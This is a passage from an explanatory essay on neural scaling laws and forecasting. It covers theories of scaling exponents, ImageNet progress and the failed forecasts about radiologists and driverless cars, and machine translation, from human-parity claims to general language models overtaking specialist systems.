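An explanation of the curves might show when progress in one domain should carry over to another. Sharma and Kaplan's theory starts from the idea that data vary in fewer ways than their raw size suggests. A photograph of a face may contain a million numbers, but far fewer factors, such as angle, lighting, age and expression, account for most of the differences between one such photograph and the next. Mathematicians describe such data as lying on a manifold, a surface within a much larger space. The manifold's dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it.

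A network in effect divides this surface into small cells and makes a simple approximation within each one. Halving the width of the cells takes about 2^d times as many cells, and about 2^d times as many parameters. For the kind of network they consider, the error within a cell is proportional to the square of the cell's width, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error. Halving the width therefore divides the loss by 16, which gives a power law with an exponent of about 4/d. The exponent would be 0.5 for a surface with 8 dimensions and 0.1 for one with 40.

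The theory fit the results well when Sharma and Kaplan controlled the dimension themselves, by varying the number of inputs from 2 to 19. It also matched a simple image classifier. For language, an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but their measurements inside the language model GPT-2 gave at least 90. The theory allows the measured dimension to be larger when the data have extra structure, so this did not refute it, but it does mean that nobody could have used the theory to predict the language exponent. The measurement method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

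If the theory is right, better designs don't change the slope because the dimension depends mainly on the data and the task. The theory also implies that shallower curves should last longer, because the range of model sizes over which a power law holds grows exponentially with d. A shallow slope would then be a sign of rich data. But the slope alone is a poor guide to generality. Henighan and colleagues measured exponents below 0.04 for predicting captions paired with small images, which is a narrower task than predicting text in general.

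Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a model transferred to a new task may be zooming in on one region of a surface it has already mapped. That would help with new tasks on familiar data but offer little for unfamiliar data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) provides some support, reporting that the exponent for data did not change when an image dataset's categories were merged into broader ones. This suggests that networks mostly learn the structure of the pictures rather than the particular labels, which could be why a network trained on one set of labels is useful for another.

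A rival theory treats knowledge as a set of separate skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th most common skill useful in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model with the first n skills has a higher loss on cases that need one of the others, and adding up those cases gives a loss above the floor proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above the floor falls as a power of model size with exponent α.

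On this account, a shallow curve means that much of the remaining loss lies in rare skills. A thousandfold increase in the number of skills leaves 62% of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.07, but 13% if it is 0.3.

Michaud and colleagues built a test case from 500 small puzzles about strings of ones and zeros, some far more common than others. The average loss fell smoothly with scale, while individual puzzles went abruptly from unsolved to solved. The pattern was less clean in real language models, where a few predictions improved suddenly at one model size but most improved at several. The researchers' explanation is that most predictions draw on several skills at once. That is plausible, but it also lets the theory fit almost any smooth curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one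 for training steps.

According to the skills theory, learning transfers between domains that require the same skills. A model needs some physics to continue a conversation between two physicists, and it can use that physics wherever else it applies. Text covers so many subjects that reducing the loss on it requires a great many skills, which would help to explain why language models became so general. A model would be late to learn a skill that rarely appears in the data, however valuable that skill is, and might never learn one that doesn't appear.

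Later work suggests that skills also depend on one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes an artificial task in which some skills build on simpler ones. Networks had to train on a broad range of problems to learn certain narrow skills efficiently. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research finding that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Both findings are reasons to train broadly, even for a developer who wants only a specialist model.

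Under either theory, two domains can have identical curves with no transfer between them. Two lists of skills with the same pattern of frequencies give the same exponent even if they share no skills, and two surfaces can have the same dimension without sharing any points. Sharma and Kaplan came close to showing this when they trained networks on the sum of two unrelated functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The loss fell along a single power law, at roughly the slope of the harder function alone.

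## Image recognition: the ImageNet curve and forecasts about radiology and driving

In the mid-2010s computers became much better at naming the objects in photographs, and prominent people concluded that machines would soon read medical scans and drive cars. Much of the evidence came from a contest held each year from 2010 to 2017 on part of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their forecasts. ImageNet holds more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories, and the contest used about 1.2 million training pictures and 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Top-1 error counts only the first guess.

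### The contest years

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning results:

| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3 |

AlexNet was a neural network trained on two graphics processors for less than a week. The runner-up that year had an error of 26.2%, according to *Deep Image* (2015), so AlexNet's lead in percentage points was as large as the improvement over the next two years. The later winners were also neural networks. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

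These results form an unusual trend over time because the training data stayed the same. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that over five years networks had grown larger and processors more powerful, while the standard training set still held about a million pictures. Error fell because of better designs and more compute, so the trend is not evidence about the value of more data.

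The winning scores also overstated the accuracy of any single network. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), by the last winners, explains that their entry combined several networks and several croppings of each picture. One of their best networks, given one cropping of each picture, had a top-5 error of about 4.5%, roughly double the contest figure.

The year machines overtook humans at recognising objects, which many people remember as 2015, depends on which human rate is used. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, just below the human rate of 5.1%, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The 5.1% came from one person, who had practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives 12.0% for a second annotator and 2.4% as an "optimistic" human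 rate on 204 pictures. People often failed because they did not know that a category existed or could not tell apart similar ones among 120 breeds of dog. The best system of 2013 had an error of about 11%, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), so machines passed the second annotator in 2013, the first in 2015 and the optimistic rate no earlier than 2017.

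### More pictures and larger networks

Sun and colleagues at Google tested the effect of much more training data. They used 300 million pictures that a program had labeled with 18,291 categories, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They trained networks on samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures and on the full set, then adapted each network to other tasks, including COCO, a standard test in which a system must find and name every object in a scene. Ten times as many pictures raised the COCO score by about 5 points out of 100, from 31.9 with 30 million pictures to 36.8 with 300 million.

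The COCO score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by a constant factor. Sun and colleagues called this relationship logarithmic. Unlike a power law for error, it cannot continue forever, because at 5 points per tenfold increase in data, the score would pass its maximum of 100 after 13 more tenfold increases.

On ImageNet itself, the extra data helped much less. Training first on the 300 million pictures raised top-1 accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%, so about 250 times as many pictures removed only 8% of the errors. If the image exponent that Hestness and colleagues fitted had held, the extra pictures would have removed more than 80%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the new pictures had different categories and noisier labels, and the team had time for only four passes through them, which took two months on 50 processors. But anyone extending the Hestness curve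 faced the same problem, because the curve ended roughly where ImageNet did and further pictures had to come from somewhere else.

An earlier team had trained networks on 100 million Flickr pictures and found that object detection stopped improving. Sun and colleagues suspected that the networks had been too small and the pictures too similar. Their own results support the explanation about network size, because moving from ImageNet to the 300 million pictures raised a large network's COCO score by 3 points and a smaller network's by 1.9.

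In 2021 another Google team pushed both inputs much further. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained networks with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters on between 1 million and 3 billion pictures, then adapted them to ImageNet. Error followed a power law in compute over more than two orders of magnitude. After that the largest networks fell behind the line, and the team fitted a formula with a floor:

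error = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

Here C is compute, and d accounts for the few answers that even a trivial system gets right. The team took the floor, c, as support for "fundamental performance ceilings" on ImageNet. Their best network reached a record 90.45% top-1 accuracy.

The largest networks still improved when the number of training pictures rose from 1 billion to 3 billion. They also learned more from few examples. Given only ten labelled ImageNet pictures per category, the 2-billion-parameter network scored 84.9%, more than 5 points above the previous best. Progress looked slower on the headline score, which did not reflect these gains.

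Better performance on one collection of pictures did not carry over evenly to others, however. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, gathered results from more than 4,800 networks with up to 10 billion parameters. All had learned from one of two large photograph collections, and the researchers compared their accuracy there with their accuracy on over 20 other image tasks, after a handful of examples of each. Accuracy on the new task usually levelled off well below 100%, in line with

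new error = k·(original error)^α + floor

The floor moved when the original collection or the number of examples changed. Ambiguous labels in the new task would have kept it fixed, so much of it reflected how little the two tasks had in common. Microscope images of bowel tissue were among the first to level off. For these, a network cut off at its fifth or sixth layer did better than the complete one, apparently because the later layers had specialised in everyday photographs. A hospital with thousands of labelled slides could train the network further and get better results than these tests suggest. Still, the study found that domains behaved differently even within image recognition, and a medical task was one of the clearest cases.

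### What was left in the last ten per cent

By 2021 the best systems disagreed with ImageNet's labels on about one picture in ten. Some of the disagreement came from faults in the labels. In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published new labels for all 50,000 pictures in the set that researchers use for testing (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label. Someone who named every main object correctly would still sometimes be marked wrong on each of these kinds of picture.

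Correcting the labels barely changed the score of the best classifier in the comparison, EVA-02. Among pictures that had a valid category, it agreed with the old labels on 91.33% and with the new ones on 91.38%. It was wrong on only about 3% of the pictures whose old label was correct, but on most of the 4,150 whose old label was wrong. Its scores imply that it repeated the old mistake on about a third or more of those 4,150, presumably because the training labels contain similar mistakes. At this level of accuracy, a higher score can mean that a classifier more closely imitates the people who wrote the labels.

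General models that handle both text and pictures score poorly by comparison, so a ranking by ImageNet score would put the more broadly useful systems at the bottom. GPT-5.4 agreed with 72.5% of the old labels and 77.6% of the new ones. But it beat EVA-02, by 46% to 36%, on the single-object pictures that the original labellers got wrong. When an older general model, GPT-4o, disagreed with trained annotators on difficult pictures, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

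Some ImageNet errors were real mistakes by the model. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a network with 3 billion parameters made on a carefully labelled subset. A panel of five decided that 298 of them were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels. Accounting for these raised accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. Of the 378 mistakes that remained, about 41% were obvious to a person, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. These major errors affected fewer than one picture in a hundred, but the team thought a good system should make almost none.

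The test had also lost much of its power to separate systems, even though they were still improving on harder pictures. A network built by Zhai and colleagues scored 90.8% on an earlier set of corrected ImageNet labels, where an older Google network had scored 90.5%. On ObjectNet, a test designed to avoid the usual angles and poses, the newer network scored 70.5% and the older one 58.7%.

Researchers had also tuned their networks against the same pictures for years, so their high scores might have been specific to those pictures. To find out, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test with 10,000 new pictures from the original source, Flickr, and from about the same period. They paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about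 five years of progress.

The ranking of the networks hardly changed. A straight line described the relation between the two tests:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old pictures, the later networks would have lost the most accuracy on the new test, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the new pictures to the old ones for difficulty. Correcting for that bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points studied unexplained.

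ImageNet scores ranked networks well but didn't reliably predict how well any of them would do elsewhere. A slight change in how people chose the pictures lowered scores by ten points, and a forecast about scans or streets involves a much larger change. Later networks did better on the rebuilt test than the line predicts. Zhai and colleagues' best network scored 83.3%, compared with a prediction of about 80%.

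### A forecast that progress would cost too much

The most detailed extrapolation of the ImageNet curve was pessimistic. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers from five areas of AI and compared the systems' errors with the computing they used. The best ImageNet system then had a top-1 error of 11.5%, and they estimated that it cost about $1 million to train. They estimated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost 10^20 dollars, far more than the world economy produces.

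These figures depend on a fitted exponent. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing used in training rose roughly as the 14th power of performance, so dividing the error by 2.3 would multiply the computing by 2.3^14, or about 116,000. When they measured the computing in a single pass through the network, the exponent was 9, and 2.3^9 is only about 1,800. A formula in which computing grows exponentially with performance fitted about as well, but under it a 5% error would cost 10^19 dollars, 100 million times the power-law estimate.

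They did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or progress would stall. In a 2021 article that Mind Matters (2021) quotes, they wrote that extrapolating recent gains might suggest a 5% error by 2025, but that training the system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

Taken literally, the warning about the target has held up. EVA-02, the best classifier that Volkov and colleagues list, still disagrees with the original labels on 8.7% of the pictures with a valid category. But cost is a doubtful explanation. If 12% of the labels are wrong, an observer who identified every picture correctly would have a measured error of 12%. The 2020 record of 11.5% was already below that, and reaching 5% would mean reproducing more than half of the labellers' mistakes. The line that Thompson and colleagues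 fitted made no allowance for this high floor. On the pictures with sound labels, where the score comes closer to measuring recognition, EVA-02's error is about 3%, achieved for far less than $100 billion.

The broader claim, that progress along current lines was fast becoming unaffordable, has held up less well. Developers proved willing to pay far more than in 2020, as Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth in the cost of training language models shows. Methods also improved. Thompson and colleagues found in one of their own checks that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing, but they left this out of their cost projections. Improvement at that rate would have reduced the factor of 100,000 to about 2,000 over five years. They warned that such gains might not apply to the best systems, and they were right that efficiency would matter, but they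 were wrong to treat the high cost of one way of reaching one score as a limit on the whole field.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of AlexNet, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added that it might take ten. According to a slightly paraphrased version in the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, his reason was that a machine can get much more experience.

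Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could perform the diagnostic task, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists depended on many things he had not studied. People have since conflated the two, including Hinton himself. In the June 2026 interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled predicting that radiologists would have stopped reading scans in about five years. That claim is bolder than the original, because hospitals could keep relying on radiologists for years after a machine outperforms them.

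Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, and the American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. One hospital is a poor sample, and a supply forecast doesn't measure demand. But pay has not collapsed either, and the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Training also takes years. The New Republic's writer was a third-year college student when Hinton spoke and was still a trainee radiologist eight years later, so a halt in 2016 would have cut the number of new specialists just as hospitals were hiring more of them.

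Hospitals use AI mostly as an assistant. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thought he had been right about the direction and wrong only about the timing, and said AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

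That admission identifies the assumption that failed. Naming the object in a photograph is a fair test of one part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists must also notice things nobody asked about, compare a scan with earlier ones and advise other doctors on what to do next. As a commenter in the forum discussion pointed out, some also perform image-guided procedures, such as blocking a blood vessel. When software shortens one part of such a job, a department can use the time saved to examine more patients instead of reducing staff.

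Medical images also differ from the photographs in ImageNet. Abnar and colleagues' bowel-tissue result, published five years after the forecast, suggests that skill at recognizing everyday photographs carries over to medical images only up to a point. More training data helps when it is the right kind, and scans with reliable diagnoses are much scarcer than labelled pictures on the web.

Hinton's five-year prediction was wrong. The ten-year version expired in November 2026 with radiologists still employed to read scans, so it was also wrong as a forecast about the profession. Their employment doesn't show whether machines now read scans better, because regulation, liability and habit could keep doctors in place even after a machine had overtaken them. A fair test would give radiologists and machines the same ordinary mix of cases, including the rare ones. If machines win that comparison within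 a few years, Hinton's prediction about reading scans, the task he understood, will only have been too early, though he will still have been wrong about the training of doctors.

### Driverless cars

Car and ride-hailing executives gave firmer dates, none of which were met. In August 2016 Mark Fields, then head of Ford, promised cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021. A month later Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In October Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

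Image recognition was only part of the reason for these forecasts. The companies also had prototypes and needed to persuade investors, and none of the three executives offered a scaling curve. But a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, and the ImageNet results made it easy to believe that this problem was being solved.

Driverless taxis now carry large numbers of people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

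Waymo's service is still small compared with the forecasts. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's fleet estimates for each city, which add up to at least 3,600 cars. The twelve largest fleets serve about 1,500 square miles. Waymo grows by adding mapped zones, most recently nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It also opens easier roads first. In August, anyone in Dallas could hail a ride, but Waymo had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, the last step before it takes riders there (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

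Here too, the test tasks did not represent the real work. An ImageNet system labels one well-framed photograph and may guess five times, while a car has to find everything that matters in a moving scene, predict what those things will do, and act once. The winning ImageNet error rate in 2017 was 2.25%. At that rate, a car that had to identify 1,000 objects on a short trip would miss more than 20. Real cars do much better because they detect each object many times and through several kinds of sensor, but the example shows that an error rate low enough to win a contest can be too high for driving.

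Rare events widen the gap. If the skills theory of Michaud and colleagues is roughly right, networks learn common situations first and unusual ones late, and failures on the unusual ones barely affect the average error. That order suits a photo app, but a driver's worst accidents often come from situations that almost never occur, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A company can reduce the number of such situations by choosing familiar streets and avoiding fast roads, as Waymo has done.

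Whether each forecast was wrong or only early depends on its scope. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, so a forecast that such a service would exist somewhere by 2021 would have been right, but Ford missed its own date. Lyft's forecast about its own rides may only have been early, since driverless services are growing quickly, but the forecast that private car ownership would end by 2025 was wrong. Musk's forecast of a single trip was the narrowest, but it was the hardest to meet by choosing easy streets because the route crossed a continent.

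The same freedom to choose helps to explain why machines have completely replaced some drivers but few, if any, radiologists. Waymo can run its cars without drivers on the streets where they do well and avoid the others. A program that reads kidney images well does only part of a radiologist's job, because patients with other problems still need their images read.

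## Machine translation: parity claims, and specialist systems overtaken by general ones

Researchers measured how translation systems improved with more text and larger networks, and their curves described those systems fairly well. Microsoft later announced that a specialist system had matched professional translators. Another team found that this result depended on how much text the judges saw at once. Today, however, the leading systems are mostly general language models or adaptations of them.

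### Ways of scoring a translation

A sentence has too many good translations for any set of references to include them all. For years researchers relied on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a system's words, and runs of up to four words, also appear in a human reference translation. BLEU is easy to compute and repeatable, but it scores wording rather than meaning. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) give the example of a German phrase that the reference renders as "police closed in on him". Their neural system wrote "police stabbed him", which shares two words with the reference. "Officers surrounded him" would be a good translation, but it shares only one.

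Newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Researchers also ask general language models to find the errors in a translation and grade it. Human judges may rate a translation on a scale, choose the better of two, or mark each error.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic evaluation methods with human ratings of 24,000 translated passages in ten languages. A language model acting as judge agreed with people 51% of the time about which of two translations was better, or whether they were tied. The learned metric xCOMET agreed 45% of the time, and a version of BLEU 44%. Rankings of whole systems are more reliable than these figures because they average over many passages, but small differences in score mean little.

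The choice of metric also changes the shape of a curve. BLEU can level off while translations are still improving, because even a second human translator would not match the reference word for word. Developers can also optimise for a metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use an automatic quality score to pick one.

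### More text, and a crossing point

Until the mid-2010s, most translation systems were statistical. They learned matching phrases from parallel text (documents available in both languages) and used a separate language model to pick the most fluent combination. The language model needed text only in the target language, which is far more plentiful. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models of this kind trained on up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks. Despite the title, these were essentially tables of how often short runs of words occur, with as many as 300 billion entries. The paper introduced a crude way of handling unseen runs, called Stupid Backoff, and found that it approached the quality of a more careful method as the amount of training text grew.

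Statistical systems gained a roughly fixed number of BLEU points each time their text doubled, according to Koehn and Knowles, whether the extra text was parallel or in one language only. To see whether neural systems behaved the same way, they trained both kinds to translate English into Spanish on between 1/1,024 and all of a collection of 386 million English words with their translations. They also tested a statistical system with a much larger language model. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, give the BLEU scores:

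| English words of parallel text | Statistical | Statistical, large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system scored below the plain statistical one at every size up to 12 million words. But it was gaining about 4 BLEU points per doubling, while the statistical system was gaining about 1.4, so the slopes were a better guide than the scores to what followed. Extending those slopes would still have produced a wrong forecast. Five more doublings at the same rate would have taken the neural system to 43 BLEU, but it reached 31. In the last doubling, both systems gained 0.8 points.

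When trained on very little data, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. It turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. Unfamiliar subject matter had a similar effect. A neural German-to-English system trained on software manuals translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused". The statistical systems more often left words untranslated, so readers could at least see that something was wrong.

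The crossing point became a rule of thumb. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) puts it at about a million sentence pairs and notes that researchers usually call language pairs with less data "low-resource". The boundary is loose because Koehn and Knowles mostly used default settings, and a team that tuned its neural system for small datasets might have found a different crossing point.

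### Microsoft's claim of human parity

By 2018 neural systems were the dominant approach to machine translation where parallel text was plentiful, as it was for Chinese to English news. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) combined the outputs of up to nine neural models. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings people gave the machine's translations and the ratings they gave human translations.

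Their judges were bilingual crowd workers. Each saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers, collected three ratings for each translation, and repeated the exercise with different sentences. The test came from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams translate the same texts and the organisers compare the results.

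| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best combined system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system at WMT in 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human reference | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |

As with telephone speech, the result depended partly on which human translation the machine was compared with. The research system beat WMT's official human translation by seven points and tied with the one Microsoft had commissioned. The system the public was using scored 13 points lower than the research system. Hassan and colleagues cautioned that their result might not generalise to other languages or subjects, especially where data were scarce.

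Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used the translations Microsoft had released but changed how people judged them. They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years of experience. These judges saw the human and machine versions of either a single sentence or a whole article side by side, and chose the better one or called a tie. Four compared the translations with the Chinese original for accuracy, and four saw only the English and judged how well it read.

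| Judges saw | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, judged for accuracy | 86 | 103 |
| Whole articles, judged for accuracy | 104 | 74 |
| Single sentences, judged for good English | 106 | 66 |
| Whole articles, judged for good English | 99 | 44 |

The difference was not statistically significant when the professionals judged single sentences for accuracy, the condition closest to Microsoft's design. That fits Microsoft's finding and suggests that its crowd workers were not the problem. The professionals preferred the human translation when they were given whole articles. In one six-sentence article, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would think it described three apps.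 Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

Context explained only part of the difference. The professionals also preferred the human version of single sentences when they judged the English alone, which Microsoft had not asked its raters to do. The second study was small, and its judges often disagreed with one another, but overall they preferred human translations of whole articles, both when judging accuracy and when judging the English alone. Microsoft had shown that its system conveyed the meaning of isolated news sentences about as accurately as a professional did. Translators rarely work on isolated sentences, so the claim failed mainly because the test did not represent the real work.

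### When lower loss stopped meaning better translations

Parity claims concern one system at one moment. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, asked how translation improves as networks grow. Their networks had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The loss followed

loss = a·E^(−p)·D^(−q) + c

where E and D are the sizes of the encoder and decoder. The team fitted the formula to networks in which they had enlarged only one of the two parts. It then predicted the loss of networks with both parts enlarged almost perfectly, including some about twice as large as any in the fit. They trained on 2.2 billion sentence pairs, so a shortage of text was not holding the networks back. As a scaling law for translation loss, this was careful and accurate.

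Its connection to quality depended on which language the test sentences were originally written in. For a system translating English into German, some tests used sentences originally written in English, with a professional's German translation as the reference. Others used sentences originally written in German that a professional had translated into English, so the system had to reproduce the original German. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, which makes it easier to predict.

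When the German was the original, BLEU scores rose steadily as loss fell. When the English was the original, larger networks still had lower loss, but their BLEU scores fell beyond a certain point. A learned metric, BLEURT, showed the same pattern. This makes it harder to forecast a translation service's quality from loss, because customers usually submit text originally written in the source language.

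BLEU and BLEURT both compare a translation with a reference, so larger networks may have been producing good translations that differed more from the professional's wording. Only human ratings could show whether they were. Even where loss and BLEU moved together, the same loss did not always correspond to the same BLEU score. At the same loss, networks with large encoders translated better than networks with large decoders. RWS's *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* summarises a study in which Gordon and colleagues found that the relationship between loss and BLEU also differed between language pairs, and even between training settings for the same pair.

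### General language models take the lead

In 2024 the organisers of WMT's general translation task collected translations from eight large language models and four online services alongside the competitors' entries. They concluded that the era of large language models had arrived but that translation was not yet solved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the next year's contest, for which the organisers chose harder texts and supplied them as whole documents. Professional annotators marked the errors in the translations.

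Google's general model Gemini 2.5 won most often in the WMT 2025 human evaluation, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, according to the software company Lingohub. Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that the specialist services Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task.

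Most systems in the 2026 contest were based on language models, and many used one or more models to draft, check and revise translations. An automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT 5.5 near the top, along with Wayfinder and Lumen, two entries prepared for the contest. It ranked small open models near the bottom.

Cohere entered North Small Translate, a version of its general model Command A+ with further training in translation. Kocmi and colleagues compared it with other systems on two tests. An OpenAI model graded the translations on the 2026 test, and xCOMET graded those on an easier test from 2024.

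| System | 2026 test, language-model judge | 2024 test, xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| DeepL's newest system | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 |

Training in translation raised Command A+'s score from the language-model judge by seven points, and Google Translate is far behind on that measure. On xCOMET, the same training lowered the score slightly, and Google Translate beats Mistral's model. The two metrics were also applied to different tests. The researchers have good reason to trust the judge more, since its scores matched human judgments more closely. But Cohere also used language-model judges to choose training examples and reward good translations, so its model may have learned to score well with such judges in particular. Human ratings are the better check, and WMT (2026)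 uses them for its own evaluation.

Specialist systems are still in use. DeepL is close to the top in both columns, though it doesn't disclose how its system works. A study in *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) compared commercial language models with ModernMT, a specialist system that adapts to a customer's earlier translations. ModernMT did better overall, but Gemini Pro did better in 6 of 14 languages. For a business with a large archive of its own translations, a specialist system may still be the better choice.

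Translation is not solved for widely spoken languages either. Kocmi and colleagues had human annotators mark one strong system's translations on both tests. The annotators found at least one major error in 15.8% of passages from the 2024 test and 24.0% from the 2026 test. For German, the 2026 figure was 37%.

### Languages with little text

The contests provide less evidence about languages with few speakers or little online text. WMT added several such languages in 2026, including Ladin and Ligurian, both spoken in northern Italy, and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Older methods are still used for some of these languages. The conference programme, reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), lists a Northern Sámi entry built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. It also includes a paper on translating Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, with a general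 model aided by a dedicated translation system and word lists.

Automatic judges are also less reliable in these languages, which can harm training as well as measurement. When Cohere used a language model's grades as the reward in training, translation got worse in a few low-resource languages because the judge was unreliable there. Cohere had to add another round of training to repair the damage. The average score fell only from 80.1% to 80.0%, so a developer who watched that score alone would have missed the problem.

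### What the specialist curve left out

Ghorbani and colleagues published their scaling law more than a year after the general language model GPT-3 appeared. Their curve included no such models because they were studying networks trained only on pairs of translated sentences. A forecaster could probably have used the law to predict the loss of the next network of this kind correctly, but would have had to look outside translation research to predict which system would translate best in 2025.

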